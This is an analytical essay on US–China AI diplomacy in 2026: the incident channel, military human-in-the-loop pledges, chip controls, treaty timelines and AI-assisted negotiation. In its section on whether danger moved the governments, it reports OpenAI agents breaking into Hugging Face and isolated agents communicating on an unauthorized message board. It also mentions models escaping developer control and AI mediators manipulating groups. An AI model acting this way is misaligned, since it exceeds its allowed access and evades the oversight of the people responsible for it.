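The Chinese and U.S. governments both said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and concluded that the two governments meant different things by the phrase. Washington emphasized practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. She called this a "mutually useful ambiguity", and it probably was useful at a summit. It would be much less useful in an emergency, when an official in Beijing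 has to decide within an hour whether the phrase covers an incident.

Observers disagreed about what the May meeting had achieved on AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called it "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. Fudan University's center on AI governance (2026) thought the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and called the long-term prospects promising. Formal talks did follow, which slightly favors the hopeful view.

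Reuters reported on July 21 that a dialogue was planned. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear of losing its lead, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. If Chinese officials believed this, they went into the talks suspecting that American concern about safety was really about competition.

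### The September agreement

On September 20 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later.

The White House published the results late on September 25, and Beijing confirmed them the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers for AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)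 reproduces the Chinese version next to the American one. The Chinese version is nearly identical but keeps the name AI.

This was an improvement on May because both governments had now published the same commitment in almost the same words, and both know that each can hold the other to it. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

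But the commitment is very short. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

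In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't promise to slow development.

### Shenzhen and the human in the loop

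Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention the incident channel or any agreement on military AI.

Bessent reported such an agreement the next day, but his descriptions of it varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

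These are different rules. A ship's defensive gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first but not the third. An army could obey the third by having an officer approve an offensive and then letting AI choose every target in it. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

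Checking compliance with the understanding would be very hard. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer read the computer's recommendation before approving it. The understanding also may not require either army to change anything. Pentagon policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the understanding is shallow unless it stops one of the armies from doing something it had planned.

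| Subject | Who announced it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | Whether anything must follow from it |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Which incidents count, who staffs it, what happens after an alert |
| Exchange on testing models before release | Bessent, as something he expected | Which tests and models, and whether companies take part |
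| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, after the Shenzhen meeting | What "major" means and how anyone would check |

The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will also have to deal with their tariff truce there, which expires on January 10, 2027, so they will have less time for AI.

### When a government would send an alert

The channel rests on the same idea as the hotline of 1963, which is that a rival may mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose that sending an alert costs a government 5, in embarrassment and in what it reveals about its technology. Being mistaken for an attacker would cost it 1,000. Let *p* be the chance that, without an alert, the rival would notice the incident and take it for an attack. The government should send the alert if

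1,000*p* > 5, that is, when *p* > 0.5 percent.

Even a small chance of a dangerous misunderstanding gives both governments a selfish reason to use the channel for accidents that visibly cross the border. But an accident that the other side will never notice can't cause such a misunderstanding, so the government has no selfish reason to report it. Safety researchers would like to hear about those cases, such as a model that nearly escaped its developer's control. A duty to report them would require a way to detect when a government had kept quiet.

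The other government also has to believe what it hears. Suppose that American AI agents break into a Chinese network, and Beijing thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it was an accident. After an accident, Washington would certainly call to explain. After a deliberate attack, it might well call anyway and pretend, say 80 percent of the time. When the call comes, Beijing should raise its estimate to

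0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 74 percent,

which is hardly worth the call. Now suppose that Washington also sends technical records that it could convincingly fake after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks. The estimate then rises to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 96 percent.

An agreed list of records to send with each alert may therefore do more good than the line itself. The exchange on testing could help, because officials who know how the other country tests its models can better judge its explanations.

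A working hotline is also no use if nobody answers it. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to show displeasure through silence, while Washington considers calls most useful when relations are at their worst. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis, and the earlier failures suggest they are right.

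The Soviet and American governments that shared the Cold War hotline controlled their own missiles, but private companies run the most advanced AI. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the private sector was the missing element. A government can't warn its rival about an incident until the company reports it, and the company may have legal or commercial reasons to investigate quietly first. California's 2025 law on advanced AI normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which would be much too slow for a crisis channel.

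### Chips, copying and global rules

The American and Chinese governments spent much of the autumn accusing and restricting each other. On September 8 the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. In this technique, called *distillation*, a company sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

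Distillation matters to the talks because, if Chinese firms can copy an American model through its public interface, American companies will be reluctant to give Chinese testers closer access. This is a commercial version of the conflict between transparency and security that defeated the Baruch Plan.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips for China. The new rules also cover chips in data centers abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the best chip China could buy under license was still Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier. He said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chips, and he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

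At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China is slightly behind at the cutting edge, and a country in second place usually has more to gain from rules that bind the one ahead, so the difference in tone doesn't prove that Xi is more worried about AI.

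The channel survived all this friction. The two governments agreed on it less than three weeks after the copying accusations, so it didn't need general trust. Two of the experts Lim and Kok interviewed that month disagreed about whether trust had to come first. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, expected substance "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that the alert system requires the two sides only to acknowledge that both are vulnerable, not to establish strategic trust first.

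Sun is right about the channel. Chen may prove right about harder subjects such as AI weapons and distillation, though the nuclear treaties suggest that he should say "parity and a way to check" instead of "trust".

### Whether the danger moved them

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR later found that some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. Nobody died, but the incident was a strong demonstration that people can lose control of AI systems.

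The break-in can't explain why the talks began. The leaders had already talked about a dialogue in May, and the plan for one was in the news by July 21, before METR published its findings in August. The break-in could have influenced the form the talks took, because the proposal for incident alerts became public only in September, and Bessent described the alerts as warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models. Lim and Kok report that the break-in made calls for independent testing and common standards more urgent. But the published statements about the channel don't mention the break-in, so its influence on the two governments is only a reasonable guess.

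The channel might not have carried a warning about that incident, in which American agents attacked a company based in New York. By the calculation above, Washington had little reason to tell Beijing, because the Chinese government was very unlikely to mistake the incident for an attack on China.

American officials that year mostly expressed fear that China would get ahead on AI. In June Bessent called this America's "biggest risk" on AI, Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). When he and Xi agreed on the channel, he also said he was reluctant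 to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. Chinese officials can therefore present the incident channel as an extension of their own policy. But according to Chen, Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in the AI competition, which differs from the American view.

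The US and Chinese governments only partly share an understanding of AI's dangers. They agree that serious AI accidents are possible, which is enough for a communication channel. They disagree about the cause of the larger danger and about the remedy, which for Washington includes keeping China behind and for Beijing includes preventing that.

The simplest explanation for the September agreement is that alerts might prevent a disaster without requiring either government to give up a model, a chip or a secret. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) similarly notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. This explanation still assumes some understanding of the danger, since a government that thought AI accidents were impossible wouldn't bother with a channel to report them. But the modest, expert-level understanding that officials had probably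 had since Bletchley would be enough.

### Amodei's call to slow down

A slowdown would require far greater sacrifices than an alert. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he called for slower AI development on safety grounds. According to Lim and Kok, he also warned in the essay of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead.

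Both beliefs can be true, but together they make a slowdown hard to arrange. Suppose that two countries are racing. Each country that races adds three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost both countries *C*. Racing also improves a country's position against its rival by 20, whatever the rival does, and worsens the rival's by the same amount. A country will slow down on its own only if

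0.03*C* > 20, that is, when *C* is above about 667.

If *C* is 300, a country that races loses 9 from the extra risk but gains 20, so it races. The rival does the same, and the gains cancel out. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country ends up 18 worse off than if both had slowed down.

If both governments believed that *C* was 1,000, each would slow down without a treaty, much as the biologists gave up mirror life. In that sense, people who want wider understanding of the danger are right that it could change everything. But the 20 also depends on what leaders believe. A government that thinks nothing else matters if the rival wins might replace 20 with 200, and *C* would then have to exceed 6,667 before that government slowed down alone. Amodei warned about AI and China at the same time, though the two warnings push the calculation in opposite directions.

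China's stated position at the time left little room for his proposal. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing said that it took AI safety seriously but objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A slowdown that began now would leave the United States ahead. In the Cold War, Moscow accepted a freeze on missile launchers only once it had caught up. Amodei has also argued for years that the United States should deny China its best chips, so to Beijing the proposal looks like a request to slow down from a rival that is trying to hold it back.

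Verifying compliance would be another obstacle. Under the repeated-game rule from the first section, a slowdown survives only if each side can detect cheating before the other benefits from it. Large data centers are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, but an outside observer can't tell whether one is training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions. Companies can also improve models without building anything new. A slowdown would therefore need inspectors or monitoring devices inside the data centers, and the two governments haven't even agreed on which officials would take each other's calls.

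### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that the more worried country has the less cautious government, which is the opposite of what we would expect if public concern had to come first. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

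Chinese respondents are much more cheerful. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of them thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. (Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. People in China may also be careful about criticizing a technology that their government promotes.)

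Yet Trump played down the danger while Xi talked about keeping AI under human control. Public opinion is evidently a poor predictor of what either leader does in these talks. It may matter later in the United States, where voters can punish politicians over an issue they care about, but most Americans who say they are worried about AI are probably thinking about jobs and false information, which domestic laws could address without an agreement with China.

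The alert channel is another sign that shared understanding doesn't always have to come first. A few officials and two leaders set it up, and they didn't need the Chinese public to share the Americans' worries beforehand.

### Two rivals and a broken code

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that competitors can act together quickly on a narrow problem. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first and would withhold their methods, and they named no algorithms. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

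They also brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. The US government published these standards in 2024 to resist attacks by quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect them. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

The companies had advantages that the American and Chinese governments lack. There were only two of them, under one government, and no parliament had to ratify what they agreed. They didn't need to argue about whether the danger was real, since each had found weaknesses on its own. They also didn't have to negotiate over what to do, because the remedy already existed. Security researchers have also long warned those at risk before publishing a flaw.

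Neither company would have gained much by cheating. Neither could openly sell a way to break the internet's encryption, and both depend on that encryption. If one had published the details to claim the credit, the other would have known the same day. Each therefore had to trust its rival on only one point, where cheating would be obvious.

The government was also pressuring the companies. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies cooperated on disclosure, which required little sacrifice, but their joint statement did not announce a pause in the research that had produced the discoveries.

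The same discovery would be much harder for the United States and China to handle together. A government that learns first of a weakness in widely used encryption can use it to read its rivals' messages until they switch to something safer. Officials in either country would therefore have a strong reason not to share such a discovery through the new channel between Washington and Beijing.

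## How long collective responses take, and how fast AI moves

Agreements between governments take much longer than the one Anthropic and OpenAI reached on cryptography. The table gives both parts of the response time for each danger.

| Danger | First credible warning | Binding agreement | Measurable effect | Years to agreement | Years from agreement to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1987 | About 2000, when ozone-depleting chemicals over the Antarctic peaked | 13 | 13 |
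| Smallpox | 1958 | None, but WHO's assembly adopted the goal in 1959 | 1977, the last natural case | 1 | 18 |
| Nuclear tests | 1954 | 1963 | About 1965, when fallout was declining | 9 | 2 |
| Biological weapons | 1925 | 1972 | None that anyone can measure | 47 | – |
| Climate change | 1979 | 1997 | Slower growth in emissions, but no lasting fall | 18 | 29 so far |
| Pandemics | 2020 | Adopted in 2025, not yet in force | None | Almost 7 so far | – |
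| Advanced AI | 2023 | None | None | 3½ so far | – |

The smallpox and ozone figures in the last column are not quite comparable, because the smallpox figure marks complete success, while the ozone figure marks only the point at which things stopped getting worse. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals mainly with human rights and lets members exempt national security, so it isn't a response to the dangers in the 2023 warning.

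### Choosing when the clock starts

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment. Each is generally the year by which qualified people had publicly described the danger and governments had reason to take it up. For nuclear tests, that was 1954, when an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and India's prime minister called for a halt. For biological weapons, it was 1925, when governments banned their use in war but not their possession. People had known about smallpox for centuries, so its starting date is when Viktor Zhdanov proposed eradicating it.

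Other choices are easy to defend, and they change the results a lot.

| Danger | Start used above | An earlier start | A later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974: 13 years | – | 1985, the ozone hole: 2 years |
| Nuclear tests | 1954: 9 years | 1944, Niels Bohr's warning of an arms race: 19 years | 1958, the first test-ban talks: 5 years |
| Biological weapons | 1925: 47 years | – | 1968, a British proposal to ban possession: 4 years |
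| Climate change | 1979: 18 years | 1896, Svante Arrhenius's estimate of warming from CO₂: 101 years | 1988, the founding of the IPCC: 9 years |
| Advanced AI | 2023: 3½ years so far | 1965, I. J. Good's essay on an "intelligence explosion": 61 years so far | – |

Starting the smallpox count in 1967, when the campaign first had serious money, leaves only ten years to the last case. For pandemics, counting from the SARS outbreak of 2003 to the revised International Health Regulations of 2005 would cut the wait for an agreement to two years.

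Four of the seven dangers led to a binding treaty that took effect. For those four, the median time from warning to agreement is 15½ years counting from the main starting dates and 4½ years counting from the later ones. The later dates mostly mark when governments had begun to look for a deal, so much of the delay came before serious negotiation, while governments were ignoring the problem, studying it or waiting for others to act.

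Data on a wider range of treaties show a similar pattern. KEI, a group that campaigns on intellectual property, found that successful treaty negotiations generally took less than four years to produce an agreed text, and often less than two. In KEI's separate list of 50 agreements, the median time from adoption to entry into force was 3.6 years for the 29 treaties on intellectual property and 1.9 years for the other 21. The intellectual property treaties took longer even though they needed fewer ratifications, a median of 5 compared with 20.

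If talks take two to four years, a typical treaty might take four to eight years from the first session to entry into force. That is probably optimistic for AI, because KEI left out failed negotiations and was answering an American claim that a treaty would take too long. Treaties on weapons may also be slower. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, which covers 1976 to 2020, found that states take longer to join disarmament treaties that impose stronger obligations.

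### Two measures of AI's speed

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

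The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

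Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up their own work. Competition between companies is therefore already making it harder for the public to learn how fast AI is moving.

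The second measure is the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that this cost has fallen by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. By their estimates, AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries.

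The two trends affect a treaty in different ways. Faster progress means more happens while governments negotiate. At twice the earlier pace, AI would advance as much during a six-year treaty process as it would have in twelve years before. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, it would advance as much as it would have in about eight and a half.

Falling costs mean that more people can use a capability by the time the treaty arrives. At 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1 million to run today would cost about $35 in four years. The decline usually slows as a level of performance gets older, and Roodman and Bye put it at 4.7-fold a year after two years. But even at that rate throughout, the task would cost about $2,000. (These are the costs of using a model, not of training one, which only a few companies can afford at the frontier.)

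Both measures use benchmarks, which mostly test tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to check.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars have long worried that law moves more slowly than technology, which they call the *pacing problem*. Marchant (2011) argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology keeps accelerating while legislation, regulation and the courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some technologies then fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules at all.

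A related difficulty is the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the British writer David Collingridge. Governments can change a technology's direction early on, when they don't know what it will do, but by the time they know, people depend on it and change is expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses both ideas to explain why AI policy proposals are so numerous and so hard to evaluate.

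Ozone negotiators largely avoided the pacing problem because the main CFCs they restricted in 1987 were the same molecules that Molina and Rowland had warned about in 1974. AI systems, by contrast, change while negotiators work on a treaty. A treaty might, for example, restrict models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If researchers find more efficient methods during the talks, a model under the limit may be more dangerous by the time the treaty is signed than the models that worried the negotiators at the start.

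One answer is to write broad standards instead of specific rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) generally favors this approach because lawmakers otherwise have to choose between "reckless action" and "paralysis". The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans any biological agent, whatever its origin, that has no peaceful justification, so it covers organisms that nobody could have imagined in 1972. But a standard based on purpose is much harder to check than a list of banned chemicals, so the broad wording that keeps a treaty up to date may also make it easy to break.

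The pacing problem is a more useful idea when broken into separate delays. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes the time it takes to notice a change, the time institutions take to respond, and the time it takes to adjust who gains and who loses. In the CFC-11 case, noticing the illegal production took much longer than stopping it, so better monitoring would have saved more time than faster diplomacy.

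### Does society set the pace?

AI's effects on society may lag far behind its performance on benchmarks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but patients won't get them until after clinical trials, which take years.

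*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. American factories took around forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because owners had to rebuild the factories around the motors.

Kapoor and his colleagues also doubt that AI can yet carry out open-ended research. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. This is consistent with METR's work. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But researchers also told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

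If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments probably have years, perhaps decades, to deal with harms that depend on wide adoption, such as job losses or the decay of institutions that rely on human work. That is long enough for an ordinary treaty, though governments may not need one to deal with these harms.

The argument is much less reassuring about harms that don't depend on wide adoption. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face without any company reorganizing itself first, and someone using AI to attack a power grid doesn't have to wait for safety testing such as clinical trials. The time available to respond to these dangers depends on capabilities and safeguards, and METR's estimate is the better guide to it.

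If people and institutions adapt slowly, ministries, inspectorates and parliaments will too. The bottleneck gives governments more time only if it delays the harm more than it delays their response. Kapoor and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they want serious institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defense. A country can also build resilience, such as hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack, without anyone else's agreement.

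### Fewer parties and faster rules

The simplest way to speed up a negotiation is to invite fewer governments. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. The first round of world trade talks, in 1947, had 23 parties and took about six months. The Doha round began in 2001 with more than 140 parties and never reached its full aims.

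Nuclear arms control followed a similar pattern. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, once they had agreed to leave out underground tests. But France and China did not join, and China kept testing weapons in the atmosphere until 1980. A small group can agree quickly, but the agreement binds only its members. For the most advanced AI, the group might now be as small as the United States and China. If costs keep falling, more countries will need to be included each year, so the two governments would do well to design any agreement so that others can join.

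Who makes the first proposal may also affect how long talks take. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, found that, across 168 agreements, security negotiations lasted longer when an international organization made the first proposal, while negotiations on other subjects were shorter when one did. This is only a correlation, and international organizations may take up the security problems that states have already found too hard.

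Governments can save time later by agreeing at the start on an easy way to tighten the rules. Adjustments under the ozone treaty take effect about six months after notification, while its Kigali Amendment took more than two years to enter into force.

The voting rule matters as well. Suppose that twenty governments are considering a tighter limit, and that each has an independent 80 percent chance of accepting it in a given year. The chance that all twenty accept is

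0.8²⁰ ≈ 1 percent.

If a two-thirds majority, or fourteen governments, is enough, the chance of agreement is about 91 percent. Real governments influence one another, so the exact numbers mean little, but a consensus rule clearly gives the slowest government a lot of power. The possibility of a vote may be enough to discourage holding out, as with the ozone treaty's adjustments, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain from delay.

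If states are slower to join treaties with strong obligations, they will probably also hesitate to join one whose obligations can grow without their consent. An expiry date might help, since a government risks less by signing a temporary treaty. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one, though negotiators may choose short terms for easier subjects, which would exaggerate the effect. A treaty with an expiry date can also lapse, as New START did.

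Governments can avoid ratification by making non-binding promises, as they have at the AI summits. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, describes signing as a signal that is easy to send and ratifying as the slower step that commits domestic institutions. It cites an assessment that found average compliance of 53 percent with AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

A quick treaty can also achieve very little. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties and found that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects. On the website of Democracy Without Borders, which promotes international democracy, the researchers doubted that future treaties of this kind would be worth the effort without enforcement. They found no effects from a treaty's entry into force and thought that successful treaties worked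 mostly by changing norms. So if an agreement helps, some of the benefit may come before ratification.

### Plans and inspectors that are ready in advance

The fastest treaty relevant to AI took effect six months after a nuclear disaster. On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Swedish instruments detected the radiation before the Soviet government acknowledged the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries, and it took effect on October 27.

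The disaster created the political will, but earlier preparation also helped. Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, which diplomats could build on. Governments also gave up little by agreeing to a duty to report, since they had just seen that a large release of radiation is hard to hide when wind spreads it.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, wants similar preparation for AI. He argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and hardly consider how companies and governments would act together after one. His proposed registry would work in four steps:

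1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios.

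Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The registry would create some common knowledge, because each participant could learn how the others meant to respond. Participants would not have to agree on how likely a disaster is, an advantage in a field as divided as AI. But nobody has tried it, and Mengesha expects companies to resist. Preparation is a public good, and a company that publishes its triggers gives up room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

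A plan also depends on somebody noticing that its trigger has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. International plans have the same weakness. The International Health Regulations already required governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of identifying it, yet WHO first learned of the Wuhan outbreak from public reports.

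Verification can be very fast once a system for it exists. The monitoring network for the comprehensive nuclear test ban detected each of North Korea's six declared tests between 2006 and 2017 on the day it took place. But an international group of scientists had begun planning such a network in 1976, twenty years before governments adopted the treaty. Researchers could do the same for AI by developing ways to monitor data centers before any government has agreed to use them. This is urgent because, by the detection-delay formula in the first section, a yearly inspection that would once have been adequate may come too late if a secret project can make two years of progress in one.

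### Using AI to reach agreements

AI might also speed up the response. In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* that people worried about extreme risks should accelerate useful applications instead of waiting for the market to supply them. They particularly wanted tools for forecasting, negotiation and verification. They argued that having a protective tool even slightly earlier could matter if it then arrives before the danger it protects against. Anyone can start building such a tool, whereas slowing a dangerous technology may take a consensus.

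Better forecasts could help governments agree on what to expect, if both sides trusted the system that made them. The Magdeburg experiments suggest that forecasts might have to improve a lot, since players who knew the threshold to within 20 chips still failed to avoid disaster. Beijing is also unlikely to trust an American model's forecast of the dangers of racing the United States.

The best-known evidence on negotiation comes from a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would accept, the members ranked and criticized them, and the model revised the top-ranked one. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within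 groups rose by about eight percentage points. More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments, so these results are probably not due to chance.

But these people lost nothing by agreeing, whereas a diplomat who accepts a statement about fossil fuels may be giving up her country's main export. A 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues suggests that better conversation doesn't necessarily change what people want. In the experiment, 1,574 Americans discussed gun control online, some with an AI assistant that suggested more considerate wording. The conversations improved, but people's views on gun policy did not change.

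Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could also process each side's secrets in complete confidence and find deals that neither would dare to propose. That would help governments that hide their real limits for fear of leaks, but not those that lie to get a better deal. Even a perfect mediator, human or AI, would face a limit that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each privately know what a deal is worth to them, and neither can be sure that a deal would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain, unless an outsider subsidizes them.

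Drafting is also a small part of most delays. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol lasted nine months out of the thirteen years after the first warning. If AI had produced a perfect text on the first day of the talks, it would have saved about 6 percent of those thirteen years.

The same tools can also do harm. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given a few personal details about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human in 64 percent of the online debates where the two were not equally persuasive. GPT-4 is now long out of date. An AI mediator with that skill could lead a group toward whatever the mediator's owner wanted, and the members might honestly report that they had found common ground.

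Collusion is a risk even without persuasion. Economists have found in simulations that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to or communicating with each other. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves warn that coordination tools could help small cliques hold on to power, that rivals could use tools for making binding commitments to threaten one another, and that humanity could lock in bad choices too early. A negotiating tool would help two AI companies agree to slow down whether the agreement protected the public or their profits.

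Verification looks more promising, because it changes what a cheat can expect to gain. AI might also ease the conflict between transparency and security that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. An AI inspector might read everything in a data center, report only whether the operator had broken the rules, and erase what it had read. Each government would still have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a much simpler device, which would confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. They got prototypes to work, but the governments never used them for inspections.
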